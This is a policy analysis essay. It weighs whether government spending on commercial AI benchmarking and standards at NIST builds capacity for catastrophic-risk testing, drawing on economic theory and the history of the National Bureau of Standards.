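# Does commercial AI measurement build the capacity to test for catastrophic risk?

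## The claim, its versions and what would count as evidence

Governments test AI systems for different reasons, which affect how they design the tests. One public laboratory might give forty language models the same set of office tasks, count the correct answers and publish a ranking, so that a hospital or a bank can decide which model to buy. Another might give a single model access to one machine in a simulated company network and record how far it gets towards taking over the rest, so that a government can judge whether the model could do serious damage if misused. Both laboratories have software that gives tasks to a model and scores its responses, and staff who can tell a real result from a fault in the test.

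Governments mostly justify spending on AI measurement by its benefits to industry. Some people who worry mainly about catastrophic risks, such as a network attack, support that spending because they think it also builds the capacity governments will need to test for those risks. Others think it builds a different capacity or hinders such testing.

Much of the argument concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no power to regulate. Its AI testing unit, called "the US centre" here, began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. NIST sets out the centre's mandate on its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It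 is to serve as industry's main contact point in government for testing commercial systems, and to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

### Two kinds of testing and four assets

Commercial measurement is testing that mainly helps firms to improve products, compete, make products work together or sell them. It takes three forms:

- Performance testing scores how well products do a task. NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which compares facial recognition systems from many companies, is the example that advocates cite most.
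- Interoperability testing checks whether products from different makers work together. The US centre's AI Agent Standards Initiative has this aim, alongside security, for AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf), as Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports.
- Conformity assessment checks a product against a written standard, often in an accredited laboratory, and certifies the result. The European Union's AI Act requires it for the systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

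Catastrophic-risk tests are meant to find out whether an AI system could cause or enable mass harm, for example through cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators begin with threat models, accounts of how the harm would come about. From these they identify precursor capabilities, which a model would have before it could cause the full harm. They design proxy tasks for those capabilities and try to get the model to perform them. If it ever succeeds, development or deployment stops until adequate precautions are in place. Evaluators assume that the gap between the precursor and the full capability, in time and computing power, is large enough for someone to notice and act.

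Most of the labour is in the step where evaluators "try to get the model to perform". This is called elicitation, and it means drawing out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Elicitation is of little use in a ranking for buyers, since a fair ranking tests every product under the same conditions. Developers also often give the US centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Edwards, and customers don't buy those versions. Some questions require testing people as well as models. An uplift study, for example, compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, which makes it closer to a clinical trial than to a benchmark.

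The claim, then, is that spending on commercial measurement leaves behind four assets that catastrophic-risk testing can use.

| Asset | What commercial measurement might leave behind | What catastrophic-risk testing needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing institution | An agency with a budget, premises and firms that already deal with it | A body that can take in an unreleased model at short notice |
| Expert staff | People who design tests and can spot a flawed question or a leaked answer | People who can also elicit capabilities and judge whether an answer would help to make a weapon |
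| Test tools | A test harness: the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result | A harness that can run attack tasks safely and log long sequences of actions |
| Legal authority | A rule that certain products must pass an assessment before sale | A power to demand access to a model, or to delay its release |

Legal authority differs from the other kinds of capacity because a laboratory cannot build it by doing its work well. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that the US centre cannot issue regulations, though its findings could lead to some. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that existing public law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already supplies authority for much more rigorous evaluation of AI. It is a separate question whether that authority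 covers a model that no agency has bought.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that commercial measurement "builds capacity" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The simplest version of the claim is the by-product version, which holds that commercial work produces tools and skills that risk testers can reuse, whether or not anyone planned it. For example, someone writes a harness for a coding benchmark, and a colleague then uses it to run hacking tasks. This version could fail because the reusable parts may be the easy ones, which a risk laboratory could have written in a month.

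On the option version, it doesn't matter much if today's tools turn out to be useless. What counts is that a body exists, with a budget and working relations with developers, so that a government can turn it to risk testing later, faster than it could found a new one. Speed has some value here. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described what happened in 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger abilities in cyberattack. The White House put together an interagency task force in haste, and weeks later the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. (The US centre already existed at the time, so the episode also shows that a body on paper is not yet a usable option.)

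The option of converting a measurement body to serious risk testing is worth keeping when *pS* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance that the government will one day want such testing, *S* is the value of having a convertible body in place when it does, and *k* is the extra cost of keeping the body convertible. With invented numbers, if *p* is one in fifty and *S* is $1 billion, the option is worth $20 million. If commercial work pays for the body anyway, *k* may be far smaller than that.

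The shelter version is the political claim that a commercial label protects existing risk testers from people who would otherwise close them down. It doesn't require anything to transfer from commercial measurement to risk testing. A small case that fits is the consortium of outside organisations that advises NIST on AI measurement. NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026 and gave it a remit of measurement, adoption and innovation, yet ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists a task group on chemical and biological security among the six that remain. That listing is equally consistent with a sheltered team and with an inactive group that NIST keeps on its chart. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

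Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can accept all three versions. The by-product version is about what a harness or an engineer can be used for, which doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. The option version does depend on that probability, but a low one is enough if the option costs little. Opponents of risk testing have, if anything, more reason than most to believe the shelter version, since the label would be hiding the work from them. People can therefore disagree about the claim without disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, although the same people often argue about both.

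### Who has argued it

The closest thing to a direct statement of the by-product version is *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments continuously measure and monitor AI systems, largely in-house. They expected this work to train public servants to analyse advancing technology and to produce infrastructure that governments could reuse for different purposes. They advised starting with small pilot projects, some with commercial aims, such as funding better assessment methods for computer vision to speed up its use in industry. They said these pilots could build the expertise and infrastructure for more ambitious projects, and they thought such indirect benefits might outweigh the direct ones.

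They do make the claim about staff and tools, but they don't say that the more ambitious projects are tests for catastrophic risk. Although they mention early warning of strategically important capabilities, and AI systems that attack or defend other software, most of their examples concern bias, robustness and national competitiveness. They also ask for less access than a risk tester needs. Governments would examine what is commercially available and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could get, which rules out unreleased models and models without safeguards.

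Their best evidence of reuse comes from face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project, using a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The next year NIST used its own vendor test to examine more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. This performance test became a test for harm when NIST broke down the error rate, which the test already measured, by group. A buyers' ranking contains no error rate that evaluators could break down to learn whether a model can help make a pathogen.

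Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a more practical case two years later. In a memo to Congress, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), it asked for $15 million and 22 posts more than NIST had for AI in 2023, which would have doubled the staff. NIST had requested about $5 million and 11 posts of this increase. With the money, NIST could build a voluntary testbed for language models, similar to its face recognition test. Developers would use it to catch risks before release and to benchmark their systems against the state of the art. In the accompanying post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), Anthropic called measurement "shovel ready" and a precursor to good regulation, but not a panacea.

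This claim differs slightly from the by-product version because it holds that a single testbed would do both jobs at once. Anthropic offered the face recognition test as proof that testbeds can improve safety and promote innovation together, but the risks described in the memo are unexpected harmful behaviour and rising numbers of incidents. It does not mention weapons or cyberattack. The company also said that regulation needs measurement first, which is a premise of the option version. There is a hint of political calculation too. In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Clark recommended the idea as something that "doesn't require anything too wild". That is an argument about what a legislature will accept, not a claim that a commercial label protects anybody.

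These texts are not independent evidence, since Clark co-wrote the paper and co-founded the company behind the memo, and the memo cites the paper. Anthropic also later asked for government capacity to test models for security risks, and for compulsory testing before deployment once models reach a danger level the company had defined, according to Peter Wildeford's summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, from March 2025. That doesn't refute the 2023 proposal, but its main sponsor evidently did not regard general measurement as enough.

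By then some advocates were making the reverse argument, using risk testing to help justify funding for standards. In its January 2025 *Policy Recommendations*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to grant NIST's full request of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, citing the agency's role in evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones of the day).

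Federal policy includes both kinds of measurement, in separate places. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 covers building an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem" under its pillar on innovation, and national security risks in frontier models under its pillar on diplomacy and security. Both passages are in AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under innovation, the White House recommends guidance for agencies that run their own evaluations, research on measurement science, twice-yearly meetings of evaluators, and testbeds where researchers can prototype systems for farming, transport or health care and bring them to market. It also says regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. Under security, it recommends that the US centre test frontier models for cyber risks and for risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear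 and explosive weapons.

The White House does not say in either passage that the first programme builds capacity for the second. If anything, the drafting suggests the opposite, because the security passage separately recommends recruiting leading researchers and building and maintaining national security tests. The White House would have had less reason to ask for these if it expected the first programme to produce them. The option version has more support, since the plan gives the US centre a role in both programmes. Outside readers have sometimes read more into the text than it contains. ARI compared the evaluations ecosystem to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration, although the passage gives nobody the power to approve or refuse a model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) welcomed the same passage from the standpoint of frontier risk.

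*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) comes close to the by-product version. It argues that regulators' learning should be based on technical sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing AI systems, and that collaboration between regulators and firms needs shared terminology and technical infrastructure. It also reports that success stories are scarce and firms are hesitant, so most of this learning has yet to happen.

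### Three objections

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make it harder to change course later. An agency that spends ten years serving product developers will hire for that work, write procedures for it and acquire clients who expect it to continue. When the government finally wants a risk tester, the agency will have every reason to treat the new task as a sideline, and the chance to redirect it will have passed unnoticed.

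Capture occurs when a public body is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to check. A testing centre that depends on firms for models, technical help and goodwill cannot easily publish results that embarrass them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that policy proposals of the time let companies choose which evaluations to conduct and did not ensure that bad results kept a product off the market. Abdu and Jacobs, two scholars of information at the University of Michigan, add that companies call their own benchmarks "standards" and so borrow the legitimacy of an older institution. Whittlestone and Clark saw the same danger but concluded that governments should be involved in measurement, because firms would otherwise fund it themselves and shape it to narrow commercial interests. Both views can be right, since a public body can be less captured than a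 private one and still too captured to test for catastrophic risk.

The objection about skills is that commercial testing trains people in the wrong habits. A good product tester fixes the conditions, runs the test once for everybody and reports the score, whereas a good risk tester keeps changing the conditions until the model succeeds or the ideas run out, then reads the transcripts to see why. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, told NIST that "auditing" would probably mean something qualitatively different for models with dangerous uses than for products seeking market access. On Lawfare's podcast, Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that tests can show whether a system has stored some piece of knowledge, but not whether a person could apply it to cause mass casualties. If even specialists can't yet test for that, practice at ranking commercial products is unlikely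 to help.

These objections affect the four assets differently. Path dependence threatens the institution, the skills objection threatens staff and perhaps tools, and capture threatens whatever authority the body acquires. A harness could survive all three because career incentives don't affect software.

### The standard of proof

The claim is easiest to support when commercial AI measurement is compared with no spending at all, because almost any leftover tool or trained employee seems to add capacity. Even then, the contribution could be negative if a captured testing body took the place of a proper risk tester.

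The harder comparison is with spending the same money directly on risk testing. Let the transfer rate, *t*, be the risk-testing capacity gained per dollar of commercial measurement, divided by the capacity gained per dollar of direct spending. No one in this debate has argued that *t* is above one. Commercial measurement can still be the better request to put to a legislature if the direct request would probably fail. If a commercial budget of the same size is three times as likely to pass, it yields more expected capacity whenever *t* exceeds one third. Much of the disagreement is about *t* and the relative likelihood of passage, and advocates rarely state either.

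IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at the US centre at about $350,000 a year, so the $15 million that Anthropic requested in 2023 would pay for roughly 43 of them, before any computing. IFP also estimates that the centre, which had about $15 million a year, needed $26 million for a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million for all of them. An extra $15 million given directly to the centre would therefore have more than covered the gap to the minimal version. These figures come from an organisation campaigning for the money, and they include work on standards and foreign competitors, so they overstate the cost of risk testing alone. IFP assigned few staff to general capability evaluations because industry already does them well, though it thought independent checks were still useful. This matters for the by-product version of the claim because, if IFP is right, public money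 adds least to the kind of commercial measurement that most resembles risk testing.

For the by-product version, good evidence would be a case in which testers used a tool or team from commercial work to find a hazard, along with a rough idea of what starting from scratch would have required. The option version needs an institution that changed its task in time, not just eventually. For the shelter version, good evidence would be two similar teams under a hostile government, one with a commercial label and one without, that met different fates. A shared building, budget line or name is not evidence for any of these versions. The historical sample is also biased, because people write about the measurement offices that went on to find hazards, while an office that certified weights and measures until it closed is hard to find in the literature.

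## What economic and institutional theory predicts

The theories that bear on the claim come from studies of firms, technologies and legislatures, not of AI testing. Most hold only under fairly well-defined conditions, so it is more useful to check whether AI testing meets those conditions than to count the theories on each side.

### Learning as a by-product

The best support for the by-product version comes from research on how firms learn. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that a firm often acquires this ability as a by-product of its own research or manufacturing, and that the ability depends on prior related knowledge. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language,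 LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood programming concepts.

Someone who has built benchmarks for office software is in a similar position. She knows how much a score can change when a prompt is reworded, and how a scoring script can fail without anyone noticing. When another laboratory publishes a new way of eliciting a model's abilities, she can judge it and try it sooner than a newcomer could.

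The theory applies only where the new knowledge is related to the old and hard to absorb. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is difficult to use, and it adds nothing to absorptive capacity when anyone can use that knowledge without special expertise. So if any competent programmer can download a test harness and run it within a day, years of commercial testing give an agency no advantage in using it. The by-product version holds only if there are skills that newcomers lack and commercial testers pick up. Reading long transcripts, spotting leaked answers and keeping thousands of model runs free of errors are plausible candidates, but judging whether a recipe for a pathogen would work is not.

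Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests that waiting for an emergency to hire the people a government needs is unlikely to work well, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the organisation itself: its routines, its problems and who knows what. They cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to become integrated. They also warn against relying on a few specialists to interpret outside knowledge for everyone else, since the rest of the group needs enough background to understand them. An agency with experienced testers therefore has some advantage in making use of, for example, a newly hired virologist.

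Their evidence is indirect. They test whether firms' research spending responds to incentives to learn, and treat a response as a sign that absorptive capacity matters. A public laboratory doesn't face those incentives, and a finding about research budgets can't show how quickly a benchmark designer becomes good at elicitation.

### Measurement as shared infrastructure

In *Modeling and Measuring the Economic Roles of Technology Infrastructure* (2008), Gregory Tassey, then NIST's senior economist, uses the word "infratechnologies" for measurement methods, test methods, reference data and the technical basis of standards. He argues that firms spend too little on them because many firms use them and no firm can keep all the benefits, so governments make up some of the difference. In his model, a firm's new proprietary knowledge equals *δR^λ*, where *R* is its spending on applied research, *λ*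 is a scale parameter and *δ* is its research productivity. One factor in *δ* is *η*, which represents the measurement methods and standards that the whole industry shares.

If risk testing works the same way, a better shared harness or logging format raises *η* for risk testers as well as product developers, whoever paid for it. But *η* is a multiplier, so if nobody spends anything on risk testing, *R* is zero and even the best shared tools produce no risk tests.

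Tassey (2008), in *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure*, describes a case where the sharing worked. NIST supplies 29 reference materials for measuring sulfur in fossil fuels, and a supply chain from instrument makers to refiners and power companies uses them to design and calibrate pollution equipment. A NIST study put the benefit to these industries at $441 million. NIST was valuing its own work, but the mechanism is credible because refiners and pollution inspectors need the same measurement of a fuel's sulfur content. AI testing can be shared in this way only where buyers and risk testers want to measure the same thing. Both may want to know how often a model completes a long programming task, but only risk testers need to know how much it would help an amateur make a weapon.

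AI benchmarks also lose value faster than a sulfur standard. Tassey treats *η* as constant over the life of a technology, since industries change their standards only occasionally. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models AI benchmarks as depreciating assets. An item's ability to distinguish between models is *φ(θ − c)(1 − z)*, where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is how much developers or their training data have already exposed the item. The function *φ* peaks when *θ* equals *c*, so items become uninformative as models surpass them, and replacements cost more to write as they require more expertise. This strengthens the case for public funding, because private producers again capture only part of the benefit. It also makes it less likely that commercial testing leaves a lasting stock of tools, since a three-year-old question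 bank may be nearly worthless.

However, risk testers can use some items for longer than product testers can. A task that every model completes doesn't help a buyer compare products, but it can still warn a risk tester if it marks the threshold of a dangerous ability. Risk testers therefore want items near a fixed danger level, while a ranking needs items near the moving frontier. Money spent on keeping the ranking current buys items of the wrong difficulty for risk testing unless the two levels coincide. Exposure of the answers, *z*, harms both kinds of test, and methods that prevent it in one should also work in the other.

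### The value of being able to wait

The option version is named after the call option in finance, which is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price within a certain period. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) treats a firm's chance to invest in the same way. In its example, a factory costs $800, takes no time to build, and will make one widget a year for ever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and will stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building the factory today has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. It would be worth nothing if the firm could recover the $800 when the price fell.

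According to Pindyck, firms get such opportunities mostly from the knowledge, reputation and market position they have built up. *Options approach to capital investment* (2009), a repost of a 1995 article by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, concludes that an investment that looks uneconomic in isolation can be worth making because it creates options on later investments. Advocates of the option version need this conclusion. The article's example is research and development, and a commercial testing centre might be another.

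However, Pindyck's factory takes no time to build. Majd and Pindyck study projects that have a maximum speed of construction and earn nothing until they are complete, which is closer to a risk tester's position. If a risk tester takes two years to build and the dangerous model arrives after one, the right to start building later is worthless. In the previous section's inequality, *pS* > *k*, *S* should therefore count only the harm that a government avoids by being ready sooner, minus the cost of converting the centre at that point.

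A commercial centre can also delay investment in risk testing. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that the ability to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now. A finance ministry that thinks it could convert a commercial centre within a few months has a good reason to put off funding risk testing. This saves money if the ministry is right, but if conversion takes two years, the commercial centre will have made the country slower to respond than it would have been without one.

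### Converting an old institution

Political scientists have studied how such conversions happen. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, define conversion as a change in which the rules stay formally the same while people interpret and apply them in new ways, towards new ends. They expect it where opponents have few means of blocking change and officials have wide discretion over how to apply the rules. Their framework gives a different result for each of the other combinations:

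| | Rules leave little discretion | Rules leave wide discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily block change | Layering: reformers add new rules beside the old ones | Drift: the rules stay, but their effect changes as the world does |
| Opponents can't easily block change | Displacement: reformers replace the old rules | Conversion: officials turn the old rules to new ends |

An agency with a general mandate to measure AI has plenty of discretion, since almost any test counts as measurement. The other condition is harder to meet because, while testing is voluntary, a developer can block a test of its unreleased model by withholding it, and a president or a legislature can block the whole programme. Under those conditions, Mahoney and Thelen's theory would predict drift. The centre's rules would stay the same, but its work would cover less and less of what mattered. It would keep publishing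 sound rankings of models' office skills while those models became good at cyberattack.

Layering would be a better outcome for the option version. A government could add a security team, with its own staff and rules, to an agency that otherwise serves industry. The team would get a payroll, a building and some working contacts from the agency, but would still have to acquire most of its expertise separately.

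Legal authority can also grow by interpretation. Mahoney and Thelen mention the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak more or less deliberately in 1964, and which officials, civil rights groups and courts then made the basis of one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. But those courts had a statute to interpret, and a court has much less to interpret if a developer has only signed a voluntary agreement. Capoccia (2016), in *When Do Institutions “Bite”?*, criticizes theories of gradual change more generally for saying too little about when institutions counteract pressure from below.

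### Why the first purpose may persist

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard account of lock-in. Two technologies compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Some adopters prefer the first technology and some the second, but each also gains from choosing what many others have already chosen. While the numbers are close, adopters follow their own preferences. Once one technology is far enough ahead, the gain from joining the majority outweighs anyone's preference, and all later adopters choose the leader, which may be the worse of the two. An early lead has this effect only under increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

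Test tools plausibly have increasing returns. Each laboratory that adopts a harness writes tasks for it, and each developer that connects its models to the harness makes it more useful to the next laboratory. But lock-in hurts risk testing only if the dominant harness suits it badly. Lock-in to a harness that can run attack tasks safely and keep full logs would be good for risk testing. A format that records one answer and one score per question would be harmful, because laboratories might keep using it long after risk testers needed to study a model's actions over several days. On this theory, risk testers have a reason to take part in commercial standard-setting early, while small changes to a format are still easy to make.

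In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson extended the argument to government and argued that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets. Public bodies face less competition, politicians have short time horizons, and the people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. Groups that gain power from an arrangement can also use that power to defend it. If he is right, a testing agency that serves product developers becomes harder to redirect every year, as the path-dependence objection holds.

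Mahoney and Thelen cite research suggesting that full lock-in is rare, and note that the beneficiaries of an institution have to keep working to preserve it. This is largely compatible with Pierson's argument that change gets harder over time, because an institution can become hard to redirect without being fully locked in. On either view, a government has little reason to think that adding risk testing after ten years would be as easy as adding it at the start.

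Individuals can also get stuck. Cohen and Levinthal quote earlier work on the "competency trap", in which people do well enough with an inferior procedure that they never get enough experience with a better one to make it worthwhile. A team that produces respected rankings with one prompt per question may see little reason to spend a month on a single model. The article that best supports the by-product version therefore also supports the objection about skills.

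### Assets that fit one use

Under Oliver Williamson's concept of asset specificity, set out in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), an asset is specific to the extent that it loses productive value when its owner moves it to another use or user. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel, so its value falls when demand for steel falls. Computers are less specific, although they also resell for well below what they cost.

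In AI testing, the concept divides each of the four assets into general and specialized parts. Computing contracts, payroll systems and engineers who can run large experiments have many uses, while a bank of accounting questions has few. Risk testing also needs some things that commercial testers would rarely pay for, such as rooms approved for classified work or biologists who know which laboratory steps amateurs get wrong. The claim that commercial work builds risk-testing capacity as a by-product is more plausible the larger the share of the budget spent on general assets, and its advocates could state that share.

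Williamson was mainly interested in how asset specificity affects bargaining. Someone who has invested in assets that are useful with only one partner is exposed to that partner's demands. A testing unit that builds its tools around the private interfaces of three or four developers is similarly exposed, because any of them can threaten to withdraw. The unit could protect itself by developing its methods on openly available models that it can run on its own machines. It would then keep some of its skills if a developer stopped cooperating, but it would still lack access to the model it most wanted to test.

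### Effort follows the rewarded task

Even staff with the right skills might not use them. In a simple form of the argument in Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker divides effort between tasks 1 and 2 and receives a reward of *a₁* and *a₂* per unit of effort on each. The burden on the worker depends only on total effort. If *a₁* is larger than *a₂*, the worker puts all their effort into task 1. An employer that can measure only one of two important tasks may therefore do better to offer no bonus for either than to reward the one it can measure.

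Budgets and promotions at a government testing centre can have an effect similar to commission, though weaker. Commercial measurement produces rankings, published standards and grateful companies, while successful risk testing often results in a confidential report or a prevented disaster, which a minister can't easily count. If the same ten people do both jobs, the theory predicts that they will shift time from risk testing to the work that earns visible credit.

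The prediction fails if work on one task makes the other easy enough, for example if building a commercial test completes half the work needed for a dangerous-capability test. It also fails if different people do the two jobs. Holmström and Milgrom recommend grouping duties by how easily an employer can measure them, so that easily measured work doesn't draw attention away from the rest. An AI testing centre that followed this advice would have a separate risk team with its own budget and promotion standards. The team could still use a commercial agency's name for protection, but it would have less of the everyday overlap with commercial work that is supposed to spread skills in the by-product version.

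### Capture, and how to prove it

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry can acquire for its own benefit. The state can restrict entry, control prices or hand out subsidies. A few firms with a great deal at stake will organise to obtain these favours, but millions of consumers who each lose a little won't. The theory applies best where the state has a power worth acquiring and the public has little reason to watch.

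Stigler's theory implies that an AI testing centre that can't regulate has little to offer the industry, so firms should try hardest to influence it when it is about to gain authority over releases. The centre's good behaviour while testing is voluntary would then be poor evidence of how it would behave with legal powers. Even a voluntary centre's reputation has commercial value, though, because a company may want a favourable government test result to show to customers, particularly if its competitors don't have one. The centre also depends on the firms for models, which gives them some influence.

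People make accusations of capture easily, and much of the supposed evidence would fit other explanations. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the standard is stricter. Anyone alleging capture has to do the following:

1. Give an account of the public interest that opponents could challenge with evidence.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
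3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about, in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

If a testing centre stopped publishing its results on cyberattack, that might serve developers, but it might also keep useful information from attackers. The first step therefore requires an argument about which effect mattered more. If the centre changed course because a new president disliked its old mission, the third step fails unless somebody shows that companies sought the change and had some influence over it. The outcome could be equally bad for risk testing, but the remedy would be different, because rules on industry contacts don't limit a president's influence.

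Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes a body less useful but the public is still better off having it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the body or with a replacement. Commercial measurement can still build the capacity to test for catastrophic risk if the centre is weakly captured. If the centre is strongly captured, its contribution is negative, for instance because its favourable reports convince a legislature that a proper risk tester is unnecessary.

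### An example with lead times

How much these effects matter depends on which asset delays the rest. The following table uses invented numbers to show how many months it would take to bring each asset to the level that risk testing requires in three countries: one that starts from scratch, one that already has a commercial measurement programme, and one that spent the same money directly on risk testing.

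| | From scratch | After commercial spending | After direct spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Staff | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Legal authority | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total if built in sequence | 69 | 45 | 36 |
| Total if built in parallel | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total in parallel, if an emergency supplies authority at once | 18 | 12 | 6 |

If the government builds the assets one after another, the commercial programme saves 24 months. People who say that the programme "builds capacity" tend to have this sequence in mind. But a government in a hurry would build the assets at the same time, and the programme would then save nothing, because the law takes 30 months and everything else is ready long before. If an emergency leads the legislature to grant authority immediately, staff become the slowest asset to build and the programme saves six months. It also saves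 six months if developers hand over their models voluntarily, for as long as they continue to do so.

In the parallel case, risk testing can't begin until the slowest asset is ready, so speeding up the others doesn't bring the date forward. In the example, if keeping a draft law ready for a crisis cut the legislative process from 30 months to 20, risk testing would begin ten months earlier, whereas the entire commercial programme doesn't make it begin any earlier. Drafting a law is cheap compared with running a laboratory, though money can't guarantee that a legislature will pass it.

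Real projects run partly in sequence and partly in parallel. An agency has to exist before it can hire anyone. If staff and tools must wait for the institution and an emergency supplies the authority, starting from scratch takes 30 months and starting from the commercial programme takes 12, so the saving rises from six months to 18. This is the best case for the option version, and the saving comes almost entirely from already having an agency that can hire.

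The last column shows what the same money would have bought directly. In the emergency case with everything built in parallel, direct spending saves 12 months and commercial spending saves six, so the transfer rate, *t*, is 0.5 if capacity is measured in months saved. In the sequential case, direct spending saves 33 months and commercial spending saves 24, so *t* is about 0.73. The transfer rate therefore depends on the bottleneck. An advocate who thinks a commercial budget is 1.5 times as likely to pass as direct funding would do better to ask for the commercial budget in the sequential case (1.5 × 0.73 is about 1.1) and direct funding in the emergency case (1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75). If the commercial budget is three times as likely to pass, it is the better request in both cases. When authority is the bottleneck and takes 30 months regardless of funding, neither budget saves any time.

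The commercial column could also be too optimistic. It assumes that commercial experience shortens staff training by six months. If a competency trap made experienced product testers slower to retrain than newcomers, the 12 months in that column might be 20, and the programme would delay an emergency response by two months. The column also assumes that the programme does not affect legal authority. If companies used their good relations with the centre to argue against compulsory testing, and the law took 36 months instead of 30, the parallel build would be six months later than with no commercial programme.

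### The sizes of the effects

None of the theories supplies the numbers for such a table. Cohen and Levinthal give reasons to expect that related practice shortens later learning, but how closely product testing is related to elicitation has to be measured by experiment. Holmström and Milgrom predict that effort will move toward the task that earns more credit, but in a real agency the other task might lose an hour a week or most of the working year. Stigler's argument can't be used to estimate how much influence a developer gains by lending a model to a voluntary testing centre. The direction of the total effect is also uncertain, because the same laboratory can benefit from shared tools and fall into a competency trap, and whether its risk testers are better off depends on which effect is larger.

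## Historical cases: trade measurement later used to find hazards

Three American testing programmes began by serving commerce and were later used to find hazards: the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988), NIST's face recognition tests, and the certification of voting machines. The assets that could be reused for this purpose differed in each case.

### The Bureau of Standards and fire

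Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 to supply standards that American science and industry lacked. The office it replaced had a staff of seven, whose regular jobs included checking the flasks customs officers used in taxing imported sugar. Samuel Stratton, the first director, needed a little over three years to assemble the people and equipment for a large laboratory, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*.

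In February 1904 a fire burned for 30 hours in the centre of Baltimore and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Fire engines from other cities began to arrive by train within three hours, but most of their hoses didn't fit the hydrants. Soon afterwards a Baltimore steamship line asked the Secretary of Commerce for help with the hose couplings on ships, and Stratton gave the problem to Albert Merrill, who worked on engineering instruments. The investigation found more than 600 sizes and variations of coupling across the country. In 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, with the Bureau's support, chose an existing coupling as the national standard, along with an adapter for the rest.

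In the longer and better documented history, the fire came before the Bureau collected the couplings. An archived NIST web page gives the opposite order. If that order were right, the case would be a clear example of the by-product version, because a routine commercial study would already have been available when the fire broke out.

The National Bureau of Standards used its ordinary commercial skills here, since fitting a hose to a hydrant is an interoperability problem, but a lack of technical knowledge had never been the main obstacle. In a 1914 circular, the Bureau reported that an association had recommended a uniform thread in 1876 and that nobody had carried out the recommendation because it was supposedly impractical. The new standard also spread slowly. By 1914 only 287 of 8,000 cities and towns had conforming couplings and hydrants, and by 1924, 700 did. Many changed over only after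 a serious fire of their own. Seck and Evans (2004), writing for NIST a century after the Baltimore fire, found national standard hydrants in 18 of the 48 most populous US cities.

The Bureau's research on building fires required much more new work. Fires killed thousands of Americans a year, and buildings sold as fireproof often burned out completely. Many city codes assumed that all brick, cement and metal resisted fire equally well, according to NIST's *Measures for Progress*, the Bureau's official history. In 1914 Congress authorised money for a study of how building materials behave in fire.

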